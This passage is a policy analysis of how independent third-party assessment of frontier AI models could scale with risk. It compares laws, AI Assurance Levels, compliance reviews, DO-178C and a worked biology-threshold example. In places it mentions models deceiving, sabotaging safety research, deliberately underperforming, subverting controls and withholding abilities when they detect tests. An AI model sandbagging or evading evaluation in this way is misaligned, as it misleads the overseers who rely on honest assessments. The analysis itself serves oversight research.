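| Regime | Must an outsider check the tier? | Does the duty grow with risk? | Who can overrule the developer? |
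|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Signatories need outside tests, with two exceptions, but no one must confirm the tier | No, beyond the entry threshold and the exception for similarly safe models | The Commission |
| EU, high-risk systems | Only for some products | Partly, by type of product and use of standards | A notified body, where one is necessary, and national authorities |
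| California, SB 53 | No | No | No one before release, though the attorney general can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | The same, from 2027 |
| Illinois | An auditor checks compliance with the framework, from 2028 | No | The same, with annual audits from 2028 |
| US federal government | Only by voluntary agreement | No published scale | The Commerce Department, through export controls |

None of the regimes for frontier models requires a more independent assessor as a model moves up the developer's tiers. Their thresholds determine whether a company or model is covered. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to a scale of assessor independence, but they do not apply to general-purpose models as such.

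### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by misapplying its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had triggered the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity. The group said that a High rating called for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

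OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report on the model, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. On that reading, whether the safeguards applied depended on a second judgement about the model's capabilities, and OpenAI made that judgement too.

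OpenAI and The Midas Project agreed on the model's tier but disagreed about what it required. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the safety report, so the disclosure rules were useful. But SB 53 gives the group no right to sue and provides no assessor to hear its complaint. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and there is no public record of one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

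Officials have reacted more visibly to incidents than to alleged breaches of a framework. After OpenAI's testing breach, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from the company, relying on consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They did not need to prove that OpenAI had put a model in the wrong tier, which would have been much harder because OpenAI wrote the framework and interprets it itself.

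## Graded schemes that could be applied to frontier AI

No law on frontier models requires a more independent check as a model becomes more dangerous, but several published schemes contain grades that could be used to set such a requirement. Researchers designed two of them for frontier developers: the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits, and a set of options for third-party compliance reviews. The aviation software standard DO-178C is older and sets independence requirements for individual tasks.

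### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed the AALs in January 2026. An AAL describes how much confidence an audit provides, whatever its verdict, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-4 that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems and wider company practices | All company activities | All company activities, including hardware |
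| Access | Several versions of the model through an interface, and a few internal documents | Part of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, full safety cases, staff interviews | Everything inside every model, and authority to examine any concern | The same, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections |
| Reliance on company statements | Heavy | Limited, but auditors assume that their samples are representative | Low, because auditors check all important claims directly | Minimal |
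| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Resistance to deception | None to deliberate concealment | Can catch selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | Can catch most concealment | Designed to catch well-funded, determined deception |

Suppose a developer says its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. At AAL-1, an evaluation organisation spends a few weeks putting its own biology questions to the model, with the safety filters on and off. The organisation can find abilities that standard tests bring out, but it accepts the developer's account of how the model was trained without verifying it.

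At AAL-2, auditors also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. They check that the model they tested is the one customers use and ask staff how they make release decisions in practice. These checks could expose a developer that reported only its most favourable results, but not one that was hiding a second model.

At AAL-3, auditors track how the developer uses its computing power, so a large secret training run should show up as computing power that the developer can't account for. A determined developer might still tamper with the monitoring. At AAL-4, auditors also look for tampering by making unannounced inspections, taking apart samples of hardware and offering rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an AI safety agreement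 between the United States and China.

Wider scope also protects against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which auditors are right about what they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. They might correctly find that the public model is well controlled but not examine a riskier internal version. A later change to a filter or a tool can also make a finding outdated, even if the model stays the same.

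The requirements for auditor independence also rise. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds a wider spread of clients and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it. AAL-4 involves several independently selected teams. None of the four descriptions gives auditors the power to stop a release, although Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to need government help with enforcement.

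### Which level for which developer

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

Under this recommendation, the level depends on how advanced the company is, not on its models' capability tiers, so a model could cross a biological weapons threshold without its developer needing a more rigorous audit. Brundage and colleagues say higher levels may suit more worrying risks and companies with strong incentives to cut corners, but they deliberately leave the exact rule open.

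They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing.

In January, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, mainly for technical and institutional reasons rather than cost. AAL-3 depends on reliable accounts of computing power, which are technically hard to produce, and AAL-4 also requires hardware whose past activity can be proven. AAL-3 also needs several accredited auditors and a body to oversee them, but Brundage and colleagues were still calling for someone to create an accreditation programme. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

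### Pilots and criticism of the AALs

AAL-1 largely describes existing practice. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens it to the external evaluations that AI companies already use. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent example.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he mentions plans for pilot audits that would show how such work could start, without turning AVERI into a large-scale auditor.

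The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 have some features of AAL-2. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, for example, are long enough for AAL-2, but Apollo is examining only whether models subvert the controls on them, while AAL-2 would also cover the company's wider practices. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends going further, with continuous assessments, detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate concerns. Some of its authors also worked on the AALs or the compliance review proposal, so it is not an entirely separate endorsement.

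More access does not guarantee a better audit. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. That would prevent people from relying on outdated findings, but it would not supply better tests.

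*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that none of the existing proposals, including the AALs, audits how well the people involved understand their systems. This gap could matter more as AI does more of the research. At AAL-2, staff might accurately describe how they approved a model without understanding the AI-written code that trained it.

A company could also keep its audit at a low level by refusing access. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) discourages this by rating the system from 1 to 4 and giving it a 1 if the assessor could not get enough access. A system that falls short of basic industry expectations gets a 2, so withholding access leads to a lower rating than performing poorly. The overall rating cannot be higher than the rating for the weakest stage of the system's life. Brundage and colleagues make the milder suggestion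 that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an outside reviewer should check whether a developer follows its own framework. They offer three approaches:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
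|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | The accounting firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models, logs and test results |
| Standard of comparison | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
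| Disclosure | The fact that a review took place | The overall result in public, and a summary for key stakeholders | A public summary, and detailed results for key stakeholders |
| Response to non-compliance | No delays | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

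The developer chooses among the approaches and can mix them, for example by combining comprehensive evidence with minimal disclosure. Homewood and colleagues think a leading developer could achieve either of the first two approaches in its first review.

A control is a specific measure that a reviewer can check. For example, a company might promise in its framework to keep its safety case accurate after release. The controls for that promise could be that two named employees monitor the safety case and that staff review the threat model every quarter. The reviewer tests a random selection of these controls and reports any that the company did not carry out.

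The proposal covers compliance, but not whether the framework and its safeguards are adequate for the risk. Even a comprehensive review would therefore have the same narrow scope as an Illinois audit.

The proposal does address what happens after a bad finding. In the two more demanding approaches, the developer decides before the review which actions it would delay, such as releasing or training a model, and which areas matter most. One suggested area is the process for determining whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The developer could still choose which findings it accepted, so the reviewer would have no power over the release.

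Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may go easy on a large client they hope to keep, and that employees may withhold information for fear of retaliation. They also note that sharing sensitive information is risky, citing a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce these problems with anonymous reporting channels, careful vetting and a reviewer that sells them no other services.

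Vague promises are harder to fix. A developer that says it "may" consult outside experts keeps its promise whether or not it consults any. Homewood and colleagues suggest that developers state the conditions that would trigger a consultation and that reviewers identify commitments too vague to check, but developers have an incentive to stay vague.

When the proposal came out in May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Illinois has since gone further by requiring annual audits from 2028. Its rules on timing and public disclosure are at least as demanding as those in the comprehensive approach but, as in the minimalist approach, a bad result does not delay anything.

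Because annual reviews can come too late, Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by events such as a planned release. If a reviewer's presence makes employees behave better, it would then do so at a useful time. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist such a review because it could delay the release.

### DO-178C's independent tasks

DO-178C is a standard for aircraft software published by RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, in 2011. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those require independence. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, a page from a company that sells software testing tools, gives these figures:

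| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |

Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives. Another commonly quoted count of the objectives requiring independence is three lower at each level from A to D (30, 18, 5 and 2), so the increases between levels are the same in both counts. Going from D to C adds 36 objectives but only three that require independence, while going from B to A adds just two objectives but makes independence a requirement for 12 more. Near the top of the scale, the required work therefore stays much the same, but different people must check more of it.

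Independence here means only that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it, according to LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*. That person can work for the same company and report to the same manager as the developer. LDRA, which sells verification software, says a suitable tool can also take the person's place. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to ensure that developers correct problems.

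According to LDRA, six of the standard's ten tables contain objectives that require independence. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows that these six tables cover quality assurance and the checking of requirements, design, code, test results and the verification work itself. They do not include the tables for planning and writing the software. The programmer who writes a piece of code may not write the tests for its detailed requirements, but may write tests for the broader requirements.

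A similar scheme for frontier models could divide the work of determining a model's tier. The team that trained a pathogen model, for example, might run the biology tests at every tier. At a higher tier, someone outside the team would have to score the answers, and at the top tier someone outside the team would also have to decide whether the tests were hard enough.

DO-178C is in routine use, unlike the AI proposals. EASA accepts it in Europe as a way to show that software meets the certification rules, provided that applicants satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*). The FAA also accepts it.

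But DO-178C does not check whether the level is right. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, explains that engineers determine the level in a separate system safety assessment. If they assign Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, serious errors are more likely to get through. Boeing rated MCAS "major" in normal flight. On its own, that rating corresponds to Level C, where eight objectives require independence by Rapita Systems' count. A "catastrophic" rating would have raised that number to 33.

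Holloway and Graydon also tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C. For many objectives, they found no stated reason why meeting them was enough. The committee that wrote the standard had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why, and it disagreed even more about which levels they belonged to. The overall argument still seemed generally adequate to Holloway and Graydon, though they thought a firmer judgement would require the details of a real project. The exact cut-offs, like the steps in IEC 61508's table, seem to rest on professional judgement.

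The levels are at least simple to assign, because they depend only on severity. Van Eikema Hommes suggests using severity alone for software and for anything else without a statistically valid probability of failure. Frontier AI is such a case, since nobody has reliable figures for how often a model would contribute to a catastrophe.

### Grading independence itself

A more recent proposal grades the independence of an audit directly. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, designed it for AI agents, both as the subject of audits and as auditors. They score each audit from 0 to 3 on three questions:

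- **Who controls the auditor?** A self-review scores 0, and a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. A separate organisation scores 2 if the audited company pays it. A score of 3 requires someone else to appoint and pay the auditor, with enforceable rights of access.
- **Does an AI auditor share components with the system it audits?** Two copies of the same model score 0, because they are likely to have the same blind spots.
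- **Could someone have altered the evidence?** An agent's own account of its actions scores 0, and logs controlled by the company score 1.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, so a well-funded outside auditor that relied on the company's own logs would get only a 1.

The second question matters when developers use AI to check AI. Suppose a model and its AI auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a given fault 4% of the time:

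0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the figure triples:

0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

Adding more copies of the auditor helps little, because at that correlation any number of them is equivalent to at most two independent opinions. Anthropic's use of Claude to review part of the company's own risk assessment would score 0 on this question, although people at the company also reviewed the assessment.

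Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, not from real audits, so it illustrates the danger of shared weaknesses but does not measure it. They also warn that a high grade is of little use if the auditors ask the wrong questions.

### How the schemes compare

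| Scheme | What raises the grade | What the grade changes | Who sets it | Is the classification itself checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A higher SIL or worse consequences, and sometimes novelty | How separate the assessor must be: person, department or organisation | The company's analysts | Yes, by an assessor whose independence depends on the consequences |
| AALs | A need for more confidence in the audit | Scope, access, duration, methods and the auditor's independence | Left open | No rule for checking the choice of AAL, but auditors can examine tier determinations |
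| Compliance reviews | The developer's ambition | The reviewer, evidence, disclosure and response | The developer | Only whether the developer followed its own process |
| DO-178C | A worse possible effect of failure | The number of objectives, and how many require independence | Engineers, in a separate safety assessment | Not within the standard |

IEC 61508 and DO-178C set the grade according to the danger, but neither AI proposal has a rule connecting the grade to a model's capability tier, so a developer could choose a minimalist review for its most dangerous model. The AALs examine the tier itself most closely, since auditors at AAL-2 repeat some of the tests behind it and auditors at AAL-3 can question any decision. DO-178C would specify precisely who checks each task, but a developer that adopted it alone could still put a model in the wrong tier while correctly following every rule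 for that tier.

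## Which independence scale would fit frontier models

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord in which large AI companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators check their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with checks of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules.

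An independence scale would fill this gap. Choosing one means deciding which fact about a model determines how independent its assessor must be (the trigger), and what changes from grade to grade, such as the assessor's employer, access or methods.

### Four possible triggers

The developer's own capability tier is the obvious trigger for stricter assessment because the developer has to determine it anyway, but a model rated too low would then get a weaker check. The Frontier Model Forum suggests basing the depth of outside assessment partly on how close a model is to a threshold. Limited confirmation of the developer's work may be enough for a model far below the threshold, while one near it might also need assessors who use their own methods.

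Checking models more closely when they score near the threshold would catch near misses. But the developer measures that distance with its own tests, and the more those tests underestimate a model, the safer it looks. Suppose the threshold is 70% on a biology test. A model that scores 66% gets close attention, but a model that could score 80% gets a light check if the testers fail to draw out what it knows and record 30%.

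A second option is to choose the assessor based on the consequences if the model had crossed the threshold. IEC already chooses the assessor of a hazard analysis this way. For a frontier model, the consequences would be the deaths that could follow if it had the dangerous ability and its safeguards failed, regardless of its test score. But the choice of assessor would then depend only on the threshold, so a simple chatbot would need the same assessor as the most capable model in the world. Some consequences are also hard to estimate. For example, automated AI research kills nobody directly, and experts disagree about what it would lead to.

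Novelty is a sensible reason for more scrutiny, because a new training method can make old tests misleading. However, a developer can produce a dangerous model just by building a larger version of a familiar design.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is easier to verify than any of these. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a compute threshold. Brundage and colleagues warn that such thresholds become outdated. Early rules counted the computing power used in a model's initial training, but reinforcement learning and the computing power used to run a model have since become more important. A model trained on specialised data might also be dangerous in one field despite a small training run and poor general test scores.

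Four hypothetical models show where each trigger would demand a more independent assessor:

| Model | Developer's tier | Consequence | Novelty | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model whose weapons ability the developer's tests miss | No | Yes | Only if the design is new | Yes |
| Small biology model with a weapons ability that nobody tested for | No | Yes | Only if the design is new | No |
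| Larger version of a familiar model, which the developer correctly places above the threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small chatbot with no dangerous abilities | No | Yes | No | No |

The consequence trigger produces only one error here, an unnecessary check on the chatbot. An entry condition could prevent most such checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a model might qualify for auditing in any of several ways, such as through its general capabilities or a specific area of risk. The small biology model could then qualify because of its training data. Once a model qualified, the consequence would determine how independent its assessor had to be.

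### What could change from grade to grade

IEC 61508 grades independence only by the assessor's place in the organisation. It therefore barely distinguishes between outside assessors, because METR and most of its peers already meet the highest degree. These assessors could still differ in their access, method, payment and authority over release.

Access limits what an assessor can find, but the number of documents provided is a poor measure of access. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and he thinks auditors mainly need access to people. A grade should therefore specify whom the assessor can question as well as which files it can read.

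Independence of method depends on whether the assessor repeats the developer's tests or designs its own. OpenAI says it scopes independent laboratory work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, this testing covered offensive cybersecurity and the model's ability to plan laboratory work, among other subjects. This kind of independence is therefore already practical. But OpenAI treats the results as a supplement to its own evaluations, so a conflicting result does not necessarily change the tier.

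Assessors can forgo payment from developers without waiting for a new law or levy. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the nonprofit accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also evaluated two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement. Financial pressure can distort a safety finding at any tier, so there is little reason, apart from cost, to require independent payment only at the top tier.

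The person who judges the evidence does not have to be the one who decides on release. Amodei would let the government block or deter a deployment based on a third-party assessment. This power would cover only cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up these risks, and would include protections against political favouritism. The assessor would still only advise, as under IEC 61508, but someone outside the company could act on the advice.

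### A model just below the biological-weapons threshold

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at significant help for novices in making a biological weapon. It decides that a model has reached the threshold if it answers at least 70 of 100 laboratory questions correctly. A new model answers 66. The developer places it in the lower tier, with only ordinary safeguards. All of these numbers are invented, but they show what each rule would require:

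| Rule | Who would have to check the finding | If the model had answered 70 correctly |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, Table 4 | An independent organisation, possibly in-house | The same |
| ISO 26262, review at I3 | Someone from an independent department or organisation, possibly in-house | The same |
| AAL-2 | An accredited outside organisation, probably with biosafety specialists | The same |
| Outside check only above the developer's threshold | Nobody outside the developer | An outside assessor |

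Under Table 4, the tier determination corresponds to the hazard and risk analysis. A biological weapon could kill very many people, which puts it in the highest consequence category and calls for an independent organisation. The developer might argue that a novice's weapon would kill only several people. The table would then allow an independent department, but the novelty of the technology would probably still call for an independent organisation.

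Under ISO 26262's rule, the score would make no difference, and a department inside the company could do the review if it met the conditions for I3.

AAL-2 would apply because the developer was close to the state of the art. But Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at this level to repeat only a sample of the developer's tests, so the audit could miss the problem if its sample left out the biology test.

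The rule based on the developer's tier does worst. Four more correct answers would have brought in an outside assessor, yet a difference of four is within the range of chance. If the questions are a random sample of the relevant laboratory problems, the uncertainty in the score is:

standard error = √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 100) = 0.047

Two standard errors on either side give a range of about 57% to 75%, which includes the threshold. The developer would need more than 500 questions to show that a score of 66% was clearly below 70%. An assessor with no specialist knowledge of biology could reject the finding on this ground alone.

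The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors commonly repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold, so this result would also be a candidate for repeating. But the Forum's guidance is voluntary, and it would not lead assessors to retest a model that had wrongly scored 30%.

### Why the second check needs its own tests

Repeating a test can reveal errors in running it. The Forum mentions biased scoring and models that are unexpectedly sensitive to small changes in wording. But if the 100 questions measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the skills needed to make a weapon, an assessor who repeats them will get about the same misleading score.

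An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the developer misses a crossed threshold with probability 0.1. If a second check has the same error rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the developer's, the chance that both miss it is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Now suppose the second assessor reuses the developer's tests and misses 70% of the cases that the developer missed:

0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

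Of 1,000 models that had crossed a threshold, the developer would miss 100. The unrelated check would miss 10 of those 100, while the repeated tests would miss 70.

The assessor with its own tests does not have to be as good as the developer. If it missed 30% of crossed thresholds, three times the developer's rate, the joint figure would be 0.03, still less than half of 0.07. This partly answers the worry that outsiders know less about the model, because a weaker test that fails for different reasons can add more than a careful repetition of the developer's tests.

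Nobody has measured these rates for frontier models, and fully unrelated errors are unlikely. Krywko reports research by Transluce in which models' behaviour changed with who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer supposed AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. If a model withholds an ability whenever it detects signs of a test, two well-designed tests could both miss that ability.

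Neither IEC's degrees of independence nor I3 requires the assessor to use different tests. An independent organisation could meet Table 4 and still leave the joint figure at 0.07. A scale for frontier models should therefore add a requirement about method. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be free to choose their own measures and criteria. They also want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the auditors' questions without consent, so that the tests stay independent for the next model.

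### Whether every model would get the strictest grade

Most frontier models would have several of the five factors, such as novelty and complexity, that lead IEC to favour a more independent assessor. If the higher entry always applied, Table 4 would require an independent department for one death and an independent organisation for several or very many deaths. Developers set their thresholds for catastrophes, so nearly every tier determination would need an independent organisation, and the scale would barely distinguish between them.

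Novelty therefore doesn't work as a trigger at the frontier, but a fixed high requirement still could. ISO 26262 deliberately sets the same grade of independence for every review of a hazard analysis. A developer could likewise be required to use an independent organisation for every tier determination, while the assessor's access, methods and time scaled with the possible harm. The AALs already grade these three features.

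Cost is a more serious worry. Desai argues that the market will have gaps if smaller firms cannot afford assurance, and Brundage and colleagues note that small startups might abandon products because they could not manage even a basic audit. An entry condition would spare most of these firms. Brundage and colleagues also mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, which would help a small company whose model met the condition but posed little danger. Granting an exemption involves a judgement about risk, so the regulator should make that decision, not the company.

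### Assessing without an agreed pass mark

Frontier AI has few written requirements as clear as a required response time for a shutdown valve. According to Brundage and colleagues, there is no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria. The Frontier Model Forum says the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

An assessor can still judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In the biological case, an assessor could show that 100 questions were too few, even without knowing the ideal pass mark.

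Fixing the criteria in advance would also help. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. The developer and assessor could agree on the number of questions and the 70% threshold while the model was still in training, so that neither could change them after seeing a score of 66%. IEC 61508 similarly requires both assessors and managers to approve the assessment plan. An oversight body could also give two auditors the same evidence and compare their conclusions to find out how much the result depends on the individual assessor.

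This objection therefore does not rule out reviews of the developer's reasoning, such as those under IEC 61508 and I3. Power to block a release is harder to defend, because a developer could reasonably ask what standard its model had failed. Amodei expects authorised evaluators to work to "certain standards", but those do not exist yet. Until they do, a cautious default could replace the veto. If the assessor cannot confirm that a model is below a threshold, the developer would apply the safeguards for the higher tier. Anthropic followed a similar rule with Claude Opus 4, although its own staff judged the evidence.

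An agreed standard can also be too narrow to help. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### The shortage of assessors

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that there is still a shortage of people who can both draw out a model's abilities and understand a specialised field. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, which would rule out most small groups working alone.

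The pool of assessors that everyone trusts may be even smaller. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked over close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on AI risks. Even an assessor with no financial stake in a developer may not convince people who distrust the assessor's politics or donors.

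A rough calculation shows which designs are affordable. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, takes 24 person-months. Suppose each of the twelve companies that had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025 needed five assessments of that size once a year:

12 × 5 × 24 = 1,440 person-months, or 120 people working full-time

That would be demanding but possible for a field of a few hundred specialists. Repeating all five assessments at every company for each of six releases a year would take 720 people, more than the field had at the start of 2026.

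AAL-2 is therefore feasible despite the shortage if only the most advanced developers need it and auditors do not repeat all their work for each model. Applying AAL-3 to the whole industry is not feasible, because it requires several audit organisations to work with each company for years.

In-house review under I3 or Table 4 needs the fewest outsiders, and the Forum accepts that sufficiently independent internal assessors can carry out open-ended tests. But staff at frontier developers often own shares in their company. I3's conditions on management, resources and release authority do not cover shareholdings, so an internal reviewer with a large stake could meet them and still want the model to sell. Developers could use internal reviewers for less severe risks and save scarce outsiders for thresholds where very many people could die.

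The supply of auditors can also grow. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving academic researchers extra training and accrediting auditors in specialities such as biosecurity. They expect large professional firms to work with specialists, since no single organisation has all the necessary skills. They also warn that auditors may turn down the riskiest systems if they could face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees, so they propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. Suddenly requiring more audits than the field can supply would encourage careless work, so any mandate should expand with the number of qualified auditors.

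### Access and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Information could leak, and Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor who works for several companies could carry it from one to another. The biology test is also sensitive because its questions and answers might help someone make a weapon.

The assessor could check the 66% score without a copy of the weights by sending its own questions to a version of the model without safeguards, reading the developer's test records and interviewing the people who ran the tests, all on the company's premises and equipment. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which people who see confidential information are kept away from decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. They also describe software and secure hardware that protect both the model and the assessor's tests, which Anthropic and the UK AI Security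 Institute have tried only on small systems not in commercial use.

Government assessors are another option. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the center, a US government body, in May 2026. The agreements cover evaluations before release and allow the companies to provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, so these companies have accepted that some outsiders may test versions they would not sell.

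I3, Table 4 and AAL-2 can all work within such limits. AAL-3 is harder to reconcile with them because it gives auditors access to every model and all relevant internal communications. Working on the developer's premises also puts auditors' independence at risk. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, who calls embedding auditors alongside staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short visits for a specific check would reduce that danger, but auditors would understand less than they would after a longer stay.

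### Releases that outpace assessment

An AAL-2 audit takes months, and a developer may release several models in that time. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A full audit before every release would therefore delay most launches or finish too late to be useful.

One answer is to assess the company on a schedule that doesn't depend on its launches. METR did this for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review major events such as releases as they happened, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change at any time. Commercial auditing is moving in a similar direction. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly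 retesting.

Periodic assessment alone could miss a model that crossed a threshold between assessments, so every new model that could plausibly be more dangerous than its predecessor would still need a check of its tier before release or wide internal use. Like an I3 review of a hazard analysis, this check could be much narrower than an audit of the company.

The developer would also have to decide which models were too similar to an assessed one to need a new check, and the assessor should confirm that decision. Much of the remaining work could happen early. In the biological case, the assessor could write its own questions and agree on the pass mark during training, leaving only testing, scoring and any dispute over the result for the weeks before launch.
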